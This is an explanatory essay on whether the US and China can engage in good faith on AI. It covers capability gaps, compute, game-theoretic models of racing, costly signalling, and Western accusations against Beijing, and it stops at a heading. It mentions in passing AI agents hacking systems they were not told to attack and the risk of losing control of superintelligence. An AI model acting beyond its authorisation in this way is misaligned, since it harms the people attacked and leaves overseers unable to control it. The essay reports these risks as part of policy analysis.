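# Good-faith engagement with China and the chances of US-China cooperation on AI

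## The two countries, and what good-faith engagement means

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both governments treat the technology as central to their rivalry, and both face dangers from it that cross borders, such as AI agents that break into computers nobody told them to attack, or models that help someone design a pathogen. Many plans for managing these dangers assume that the two governments can engage with each other in good faith. Good-faith engagement means dealing with another state expecting that it means what it says, intends to keep its commitments and is not using the talks mainly to gain an advantage. People disagree about whether that expectation is reasonable between Washington and Beijing.

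The question centres on these two countries because their companies build the frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, found that American companies built every model at the top of its capability index from 2023 to the end of 2025, with Chinese companies some months behind. Europe is further back. In May 2025, France's Mistral released a model that scored about 135 on that index, and China's DeepSeek released one that scored about 142. An agreement that excluded either country would therefore miss many of the most important systems. Werbach (2025) argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that neither country can fully address the risks alone. After two summits in 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI.

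Other states matter too. Britain tests frontier models from both countries, the European Union has its own AI law, and Singapore has worked extensively on evaluation methods. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands and Japan supply machines for making them, so limits on chips would need help from all three.

### How far apart they are

Most estimates of the gap use the same method. Researchers test a Chinese model, find the American model it matches, and count the months between the two release dates. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an aggregate measure of model capability. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal.

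Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter it. A closed model stays on servers that the developer controls. Two government bodies run their own tests. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and the Beijing company Z.ai's leading model in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The other is Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which published its comparison as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

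| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese against best American model on the ECI, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight against best closed models on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, on hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the frontier, on a suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
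| CAISI | GLM-5.2 against American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 against American models, on hacking only | About 4 months |

Epoch's low figure of four months measures the gap between open and closed models. It is a reasonable proxy for the national gap only because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. UK AISI's low figure is for hacking, and the institute warns that it supports no conclusions about other abilities. It does suggest that the lag in hacking has shrunk, since the institute measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of early and mid 2025.

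Estimates from late 2026 are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks it could reach nine months, and points to American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. A reasonable summary is six months, plus or minus a couple. This figure is based on release dates, so it leaves out models that companies have trained but not released.

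Claims that the gap has almost closed are also common in the news. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October. The Stanford figure appears to come from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The top American model had 1,503 points there and the top Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the lower score. That percentage means very little, because the rating scale has no natural zero. If the scores are read like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 comparisons out of 100.

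Votes and hard tests can rank the same model very differently. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's vote-based tests of front-end coding, the visible part of a website. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best models. In 41 tasks that asked for a working attack on a browser component, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated company network, it got through an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, which shows that a model can be far behind the frontier and still be dangerous.

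CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. The model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a public set of graduate-level science questions, with 91.4 per cent, but scored 41.7 to Opus 4.8's 60.7 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. CAISI is part of the US government, which is a reason for caution, but UK AISI's separate tests produced similar results on hacking.

The difference in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is larger and harder to pin down. Most of this power comes from specialised chips. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute as China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary, traces that ratio to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and says it refers to training compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives an older estimate of five to one for the countries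 as a whole. Among individual companies, Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The ratio depends on whether one counts chips, training runs or spending, but the United States is well ahead on every count.

China's reliance on open weights is the other big difference. Most Chinese developers release the weights of their best models for free, though there are exceptions, such as Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offered only through its own servers. This openness has won them users, including American ones. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among the companies that have adopted Chinese models.

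Open release complicates cooperation on misuse but makes inspection easier. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that these options are permanently lost once the weights are public. A Chinese promise about an open-weight model would therefore have to take effect before release. Open weights also allowed CAISI to download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own machines. Chinese testers cannot do that with the closed American models, so they have to rely much more on what the companies choose to disclose.

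Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian took up this argument by asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of losing drives the American position more than any benchmark does. The gap also affects Chinese calculations. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, quotes former White House official Chris McGuire as saying that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

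### Three meanings of good faith

"Good faith" can mean three things, and a government can have one without the others. The first is sincere concern, meaning that officials worry about an AI risk for their own reasons and would act on it even if nobody were watching. The second is an intent to keep promises. The third is not using the talks mainly to collect intelligence, win concessions on other matters or slow the other side down.

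Suppose a government fears losing control of AI agents. It promises to report serious incidents and does so. But at every meeting, its delegates steer the discussion towards how well the other country's models can hack, and pass the answers to their own cyber forces. This government is sincere and keeps its word, but it is still exploiting the talks. A government may also care little about the risk and still keep a promise about it, because breaking the promise would do it too much harm.

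"Can we trust them?" is too broad a question for either Beijing or Washington, because each meaning of good faith requires different evidence. A government shows sincere concern mostly through what it does at home. An intent to keep promises matters less if outsiders can check compliance. The danger of exploitation depends largely on what the two sides discuss.

Some forms of engagement require only some elements of good faith. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest and the two compare notes. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, does not ask either side to believe the other's pledges. He thinks a long technical conversation will usually reveal whether the other side's participants have thought hard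 about a risk, which is some evidence of concern but does not guarantee action. To guard against exploitation, he says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for looser chip controls.

That last condition is debatable. States trade concessions in most negotiations, and asking for something in return is not in itself bad faith. Sheehan's reason for the rule is practical, that safety work done as a grudging favour to a foreign government will be poor. By the same standard, American officials would be acting in bad faith if they joined talks mainly to find new grounds for restrictions.

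### Competition, racing and conflict

Competition means that each country tries to have better models, more chips and more customers. Racing is the narrower case in which a developer or government cuts safety for speed, usually because it expects the other side to do the same. Conflict is deliberate harm, from sabotage of a data centre to war. Competition can lead to racing, and racing can make conflict more likely, but neither step is inevitable. Sheehan writes that China has spent four years building the world's most detailed AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing its companies. If he is right, a country can compete hard without racing, at least on the risks those rules cover.

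Rivals have also cooperated on particular dangers while competing over everything else. The United States and the Soviet Union worked to prevent accidental nuclear escalation and the spread of nuclear weapons, because each saw that a mistaken launch would be a disaster for both. Werbach treats the safety of frontier models as the closest equivalent, and notes that President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. VOA describes a similar mix in 2026, with President Trump not wanting to share America's lead with China but his government agreeing to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents.

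Werbach notes that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws, are valuable to armies and spies, and he expects neither country to give them up. Preventing accidents is easier to cooperate on. Safety knowledge can also make models more capable, so Sheehan suggests weighing the two effects: a technique that made models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

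The main kinds of cooperation, roughly from the least demanding to the most, are these:

- Exchanging information: officials explain how their country tests and regulates AI.
- Warning of incidents: one government quickly tells the other about a serious AI-related event.
- Sharing safety methods: experts pass on tests for dangerous capabilities and ways of containing them.
- Parallel measures: each government adopts safeguards of its own and lets the other see them.
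- Common standards: both countries accept the same methods of evaluating a model.
- Narrow pledges: both renounce one particular use, as they did with nuclear launch decisions.
- Binding limits: both accept enforceable rules on what their developers may train or release.

The answers to three questions determine how far down that list the two countries can get. Is it justified to assume good faith, in any of its three meanings? Why is competition the default, even where both sides would gain from restraint? And what would have to change in incentives, verification or the design of agreements to make cooperation achievable?

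## Why each country has reason to race

The United States and China could both prefer that neither sacrifice safety for speed, and still end up racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how this can happen.

Take a simplified case in which two countries each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or to restrain themselves. Restraint means holding back enough to keep the work safe. Each government ends up with one of four payoffs, which are numbers that stand for how much it values the outcome:

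- R: both countries restrain.
- T: it races while the other restrains.
- P: both race.
- S: it restrains while the other races.

R, T, P and S are the standard game theory labels for reward, temptation, punishment and "sucker's payoff". Nearly everyone in this debate ranks R above P, and most put S at the bottom, because a country that holds back alone may fall behind for good. They disagree mainly about whether T is higher or lower than R.

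### One round, and many rounds

Suppose that R is 10, T is 12, P is 4 and S is 0. These numbers and the variations on them below are invented. If the other country restrains, a government gets 12 by racing and 10 by restraining. If the other country races, it gets 4 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better either way (game theorists say it "dominates"), so both countries race and get 4 when they could have had 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Learning that the other side is sincere doesn't help here, because a government certain of the other's restraint would still do better by racing.

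Now let T be 8, perhaps because a country that races alone might lose control of what it builds. The best reply to restraint is then restraint, while the best reply to racing is still racing. This is the assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. A government's best choice depends on p, the chance it gives to the other's restraint. Restraining brings it pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing brings it pT + (1 − p)P, so restraint is at least as good when

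p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With these payoffs, the threshold is 4 / (2 + 4), or two thirds. A government that puts the chance of the other holding back at 60 per cent will race, even though it would prefer that neither did. The threshold is above one half because a government loses more by holding back when the other races (P − S = 4) than by racing when the other holds back (R − T = 2).

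Governments also choose more than once, which can rescue cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. Go back to T = 12, and suppose that both countries restrain until one of them races, after which both race for good. A government that breaks ranks gets 12 once and 4 in every later round, instead of 10 throughout. Whether this tempts it depends on its discount factor, δ, which is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to it now. Restraint holds if R/(1 − δ) is at least T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to

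δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Here the minimum discount factor is 2/8, or 0.25, so even a very impatient government would keep to the bargain. But the calculation assumes that the other side notices a breach within one round and that another round follows. If the chance of another round is only one in five, a discount factor of 0.9 is effectively 0.18, which is below the minimum, and the bargain fails. Whether the bargain holds therefore depends largely on whether a country could win the AI race permanently.

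### The security dilemma

A country's preparations also change how the other country sees its own choices. The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states respond, and all may end up worse off, even if they all wanted only security.

Jervis identified two conditions that affect how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence is easier, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone and can safely wait. If attack is easier, a state gains by striking first and has reason to fear even a small lead by its rival. The second is whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can show its intentions by what it builds. The danger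 is greatest when attack has the advantage and offensive preparations look the same as defensive ones.

AI may be close to that situation, though nobody knows how attack and defence will balance out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects warnings that AI could help states invent biological weapons, or find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power relies on to retaliate. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field) was behind them. The paper adds that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quicker to fire in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that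 it was ahead.

Whether outsiders can tell peaceful from threatening AI work is just as contested. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This is plausible for a secret state programme, but less so now, when companies develop frontier models and sell them to the public. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) notes that serving customers, safety research and training stronger models all use the same chips. A large new data centre could therefore be for any of these purposes.

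In these conditions, "reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression", as *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on Eric Drexler's blog, puts it. There are examples on both sides. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to develop human-level AI before anyone else. Supporters could call this insurance, but a Chinese planner could reasonably see it as a bid for dominance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the announcement as proof that the United States must not stop.

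### What models of the race add

The four-payoff game treats safety as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not work as intended, the result is a disaster for everyone.

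A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. With e at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by departing alone. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

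| | No knowledge | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams make it more dangerous in this example. More surprisingly, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader always wins but has to cut safety until the runner-up has no reason to cut corners to overtake it. The leader's safety level is then the capability gap between them divided by the level of enmity, e. If e is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the gap is 1, it can be perfectly safe.

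A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), complicates this finding. It models states that can sacrifice the safety of a dangerous military technology to perform better in a race. Races in the model were usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improved the chance of victory. Information about rivals could raise risk, but it could also lower it, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

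The models deal with information about how capable a rival is, and public tests already put China roughly six months behind. Information about whether a rival is keeping a promise instead raises p, the chance of restraint, which cooperation in an assurance game depends on. These results are therefore not a case against openness between Washington and Beijing.

Roussel and colleagues' model is closer to the choice the two governments face. A leader and a laggard each decide whether to race or pause. Pausing is safe, but if a racer wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how sure both are that superintelligence is possible, and C, which measures how bad a disaster would be relative to the value of a safe win. In this model a disaster can be many times worse than a rival's victory, whereas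 in Armstrong and colleagues' model it is never worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity.

Suppose the two countries are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). In the model, if C is below about 1.6, mutual racing is the only stable result. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the countries are in an assurance game, in which mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Above 8.9, each country would pause whatever the other did. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because each side is less confident that sprinting would win.

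In the model, the country behind is also harder to persuade. If the leader would win an even race 73 per cent of the time, it joins a pause once C reaches about 0.4, but the laggard joins only once C reaches 2.8. The laggard needs more persuading because a pause in this model makes the contest safe without cancelling it, so the laggard still expects to lose. If losing mattered less, with the winner's advantage at 0.7 instead of 1, the laggard's threshold would fall to about 1.7. An agreement to share the gains of AI would therefore matter most to China, which is currently behind. *The IAEA Solution* presents an abstract model of such bargains, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. When the prize is large, whether this works depends on the gap between them.

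These figures depend heavily on their assumptions. The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, and Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of the group are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to fear disaster more, but most of their evidence consists of American polls, open letters, and official action in the United States and Britain, and little of it concerns Beijing.

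### Would the winner dominate?

A government has most reason to race if it believes that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. This belief both raises T and lowers S. In the assurance game above, lowering S from 0 to −12 would raise the threshold for restraint from 67 to 89 per cent, even with everything else unchanged.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, where he compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons. The argument assumes AI that can do most human work, including research. Many copies of it working together would speed up science, the economy and the design of weapons. If they also sped up AI research, each generation would build the next one faster, in what researchers call an intelligence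 explosion, and a small lead could become an enormous one.

Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions for a leap in AI to give one state military dominance. The leap has to be sudden, because rivals would match a gradual improvement or step in to stop it. It also has to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state cannot dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would be decisive. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at all cognitive tasks.) The argument for racing assumes that, at some level of capability, AI would let its holder dominate a rival one level below. But dominance might require, say, level 30 against a rival's level 15, and a lead that large would be hard to build and keep. A follower can learn from the leader's models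 or steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security against theft in 2025 at two or three on a five-point scale, where five would stop the best-resourced states. A desperate rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres. And military strength may depend more on the number of weapons than on the quality of software.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the prospect of an intelligence explosion weakens the case for racing. AI gives a person or state an advantage only if they control it. Very rapid progress makes loss of control more likely, and in that case no country dominates.

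They accept that none of this is conclusive. The record so far supports the sceptics, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with far less compute. But people did most of the AI research in those years, and Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of coding agents may already be the early stage of a self-reinforcing cycle. Such a cycle could turn a lag of months into a large gap in capability. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the takeoff from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top experts in every field takes 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three. A country that stayed six months behind would have made less than half of that progress when the leader finished.

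Beijing has reason to take the prospect of US military superiority through AI seriously. Katzke and Futerman note that in 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". They point out that Chinese strategists think of stability as mutual vulnerability, in which neither nuclear power can disarm the other. US superiority, even if intended to deter China, is therefore the outcome that Chinese planners most want to prevent.

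### The case for racing and its critics

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: developers could build AGI soon, controlling it would give a decisive strategic advantage, a country's safety would depend on who held that advantage, and some other country is already racing or will be. Supporters of racing add that AGI would bring enormous benefits, which are better sooner than later. They also say that slowing development would slow safety research, because safety researchers need advanced models to study and work with.

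Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that superintelligence would bring military dominance, but argue that this makes racing a mistake. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The rival's spies might steal the work and erase the racer's lead, and if they couldn't, the rival would have only force left. An AI able to defeat the strongest armies would also be an extreme danger to its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a handful of people would hold overwhelming power over their own country.

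They conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. But this threshold is low almost entirely because they set the payoff for racing alone at 2, which a supporter of racing would dispute. Chinese leaders may also worry less about the danger of concentrated power, because power in China is already concentrated, although the Communist Party would not want a company or faction to have an army of superintelligent machines.

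Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how a government that understood all this might still race. Suppose American leaders are 90 per cent confident that they could control a superintelligence, so they see a 10 per cent risk of disaster in building one. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and they consider Chinese dominance and a Chinese loss of control equally disastrous. If they put survival first, they will build it because that is the smaller risk. They would hold back if they became confident that the chance of China going ahead was below 10 per cent.

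Aschenbrenner argues that a country well ahead would have time to reduce the danger of losing control. In his view, the United States could "cash in" part of a "healthy lead" to get safety right, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. If he is right, T could be well above R, because a country racing alone would get the prize and have enough time to make it safe.

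Rendall and colleagues find several weak points in this plan. Washington would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable harm. It would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intend. This last point seems the strongest, because a government that has believed for years that losing is intolerable will find it hard to decide that it is far enough ahead to slow down.

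Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the argument that faster development helps safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Much safety work also tests whether a model is too dangerous to release, which is of little use if competition makes it impossible for developers to stop. And a technical method that makes AI obey its makers would not keep a government from misusing the AI, or prevent a war over who gets it first.

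They adjust the payoffs as their argument goes on, starting from a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. (They use different letters.)

| Step in the argument | R | T | P | S | Restrain if the chance of the other's restraint is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| Mutual racing is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| A decisive advantage is doubtful | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
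| Cooperation reduces the dangers | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The last column applies the threshold formula to their numbers. Making mutual racing more dangerous does not by itself change either side's best choice, since racing is still better whatever the other side does. Doubts about the prize bring the game to the borderline, where a government would need to be completely certain that the other side would cooperate. Only the gains from cooperation turn it into a proper assurance game. Those gains assume that cooperation would work, which is part of what those who favor racing deny.

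Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction may be far worse than a rival's victory. If mutual racing carried enough risk of extinction, P would fall below S, meaning a government would rather lose than join the race. The game would then be chicken instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, each side has a reason to look reckless so that the other backs down, which is dangerous between nuclear powers.

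Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless of what the country does. This is a large gap, because many supporters of racing believe that China is such a rival. The two authors reply that no such certainty exists and that racing helps create it by convincing the rival that it has to race too. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but this claim depends on contested evidence about China's intentions.

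Rendall and colleagues consider three dangers together: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. Racers want to win because they fear being overtaken, but that danger is also a reason not to start a race, since at most one country can win. Rendall and colleagues make more cautious claims about war than Katzke and Futerman do, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless research. The risk would rise if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Taiwan adds to the danger because it has chip factories and Beijing claims it.

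These critics are not fully independent of each other. Dung is an author of three of the papers discussed here, including Roussel and colleagues' model, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is an author of two. The critics' case is strongest against an all-out race to superintelligence. It is weaker against ordinary competition, because better models earn money and improve weapons long before anyone reaches superintelligence, and a country may see no reason to stop.

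### Which beliefs decide the game

A government will naturally race if it believes that a lead will bring lasting power, that it can race without losing control of its own AI, and that the other country will probably race anyway. A government that holds the first two beliefs sees a prisoner's dilemma and will race whether or not it thinks the other side is sincere. One that holds only the third is in an assurance game, but isn't confident enough in the other side to cooperate. Evidence of the other side's restraint could change its mind.

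A government's belief about the danger of racing alone could do the most to change the game. In the invented prisoner's dilemma from earlier, racing alone was worth 12 (T) and mutual restraint was worth 10 (R). Suppose racing alone is still worth 12 if the country succeeds, but leads to a disaster worth 0 if it loses control. Mutual restraint then becomes more attractive than racing alone once the chance of losing control exceeds one in six. If the government values that disaster at −20, a chance above one in sixteen is enough. A warning that "a race would be dangerous for everyone" has this effect only if the government accepts that the danger remains when its rival has stopped.

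The incentive to race also depends on how officials weigh disaster against defeat. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that leaders might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Doubts about a decisive advantage also weaken the reason to race, because they make a rival's lead less frightening. A country has less reason to race, too, if it would lose less by slowing down alone. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, because the follower had been getting about four fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. If something like this is true, the United States has a little room to slow down first and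 see what China does, while China has no lead that would let it do the same. The United States would have less room if China closed the gap in chips.

Restraint can last only if both governments come to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. If Washington changed its preference but thought that Beijing still wanted to race alone, it would put the chance of Chinese restraint near zero and race as before. Beijing would do the same if the positions were reversed. Each government therefore needs to find out what the other expects to happen after racing alone and winning.

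## How each side judges the other's good faith

Neither government can observe what the other intends. Officials have some intelligence reports, but mostly they judge by what the other government says, how well it has kept earlier promises and what it is willing to give up. Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest.

### How much a signal is worth

An observer learns little from a promise that an insincere government would make as readily as a sincere one. A costly promise is more convincing. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to make their signals costly. They can tie their hands, by committing themselves so publicly that people at home would punish them for backing out, or they can sink costs, by spending up front on something like mobilising troops, which they can't recover even if they keep their word. International institutions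 can serve both purposes, since Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, counts them as commitments and as costly signals.

Washington and Beijing find it difficult to bind themselves to promises they make each other. An American president can bind himself but not his successor. Xi Jinping faces no competitive election, and outsiders find it hard to tell who in China could punish him for breaking a promise.

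Fearon wrote about threats as well as promises. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked when costly signals could reassure a rival. He concluded that they work if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. The gesture has to be risky enough to deter a state that only wants to exploit the other, but safe enough for a sincere state to survive if the other side takes advantage. Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War. In 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his forces by half a million troops without waiting for the West to do the same, which a leader planning to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to do.

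Scholars known as offensive realists reply that states have to assume the worst about each other whatever signals they receive. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for predictions drawn from it, though the participants had far less to lose than governments do.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much difference the cost makes. Suppose an American official puts the chance that Beijing is sincere about some AI risk at 0.5. Beijing then issues a statement of concern, which 80 per cent of sincere governments would make and 60 per cent of insincere ones. The official's confidence rises to

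(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

Now suppose that Beijing instead lets foreign inspectors into a data centre, which 70 per cent of sincere governments would do but only 10 per cent of insincere ones. The official's confidence rises much further, to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875

These numbers are invented, and a Chinese official could do the same sum about Washington. The formula also gives results for an official who starts out sceptical, and for a government that refuses to take the costly step:

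| Confidence at the start | After the statement | After the inspection | After a refusal to allow inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

In the assurance game described earlier, a government would hold back only if it thought the other was at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If every sincere government showed restraint and no insincere one did, the inspection would persuade the undecided official but not the sceptic, who would need a second, independent signal of the same strength to reach 0.84. In practice a sincere government may still race because it is afraid, so even the undecided official's 0.875 could overstate the chance of restraint.

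Repeating a statement that is easy to make does little to show good faith, because the same ministries usually repeat an agreed line. If seven such statements were each independent evidence, together they would persuade the undecided official slightly more than one inspection would.

People can also agree on what a government did and disagree about what it shows. If the official thought half of all insincere governments would allow the inspection for some other reason, perhaps to impress investors, then a government's agreement to it would raise the official's confidence that the government is sincere only to 0.58. China's AI rules raise this problem, because a government might adopt them out of concern about the technology or to control what people read.

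### The American case against Beijing

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argue in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) that China routinely exploits cooperation. In 2006, Beijing agreed to build its nuclear power programme around a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. They say that organisations tied to the Chinese state stole the company's technical data over the next decade, and that by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They also say that China voted for United Nations sanctions on North Korea and claims to obey them, but helps banned oil products enter North Korea. In their account, Beijing withheld critical information at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps making climate pledges while building record numbers of coal plants.

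They expect China to behave the same way over AI. Beijing would offer help with safety in return for access to American technology and data. It would sign agreements that held American companies back, break them, and then demand further concessions for keeping its word in future.

Their examples vary in strength. Westinghouse is a clear case of exploitation if the account of it is right, and North Korea is a case of a broken promise. The coal plants are weaker evidence. Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, China promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that it would emit less per unit of economic output. New coal plants make those targets harder to reach, but building them does not in itself break the promise.

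COVID-19 may be the most relevant example for AI. A channel for warnings about AI incidents would need each government to report embarrassing accidents quickly, and Chinese officials were slow to share information about the outbreak in early 2020. De la Bruyère and Picarsic complain that China withheld information, and they think the virus probably came from a Chinese laboratory. American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the virus's origin, but the complaint about withheld information doesn't depend on it.

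### The Chinese case against Washington

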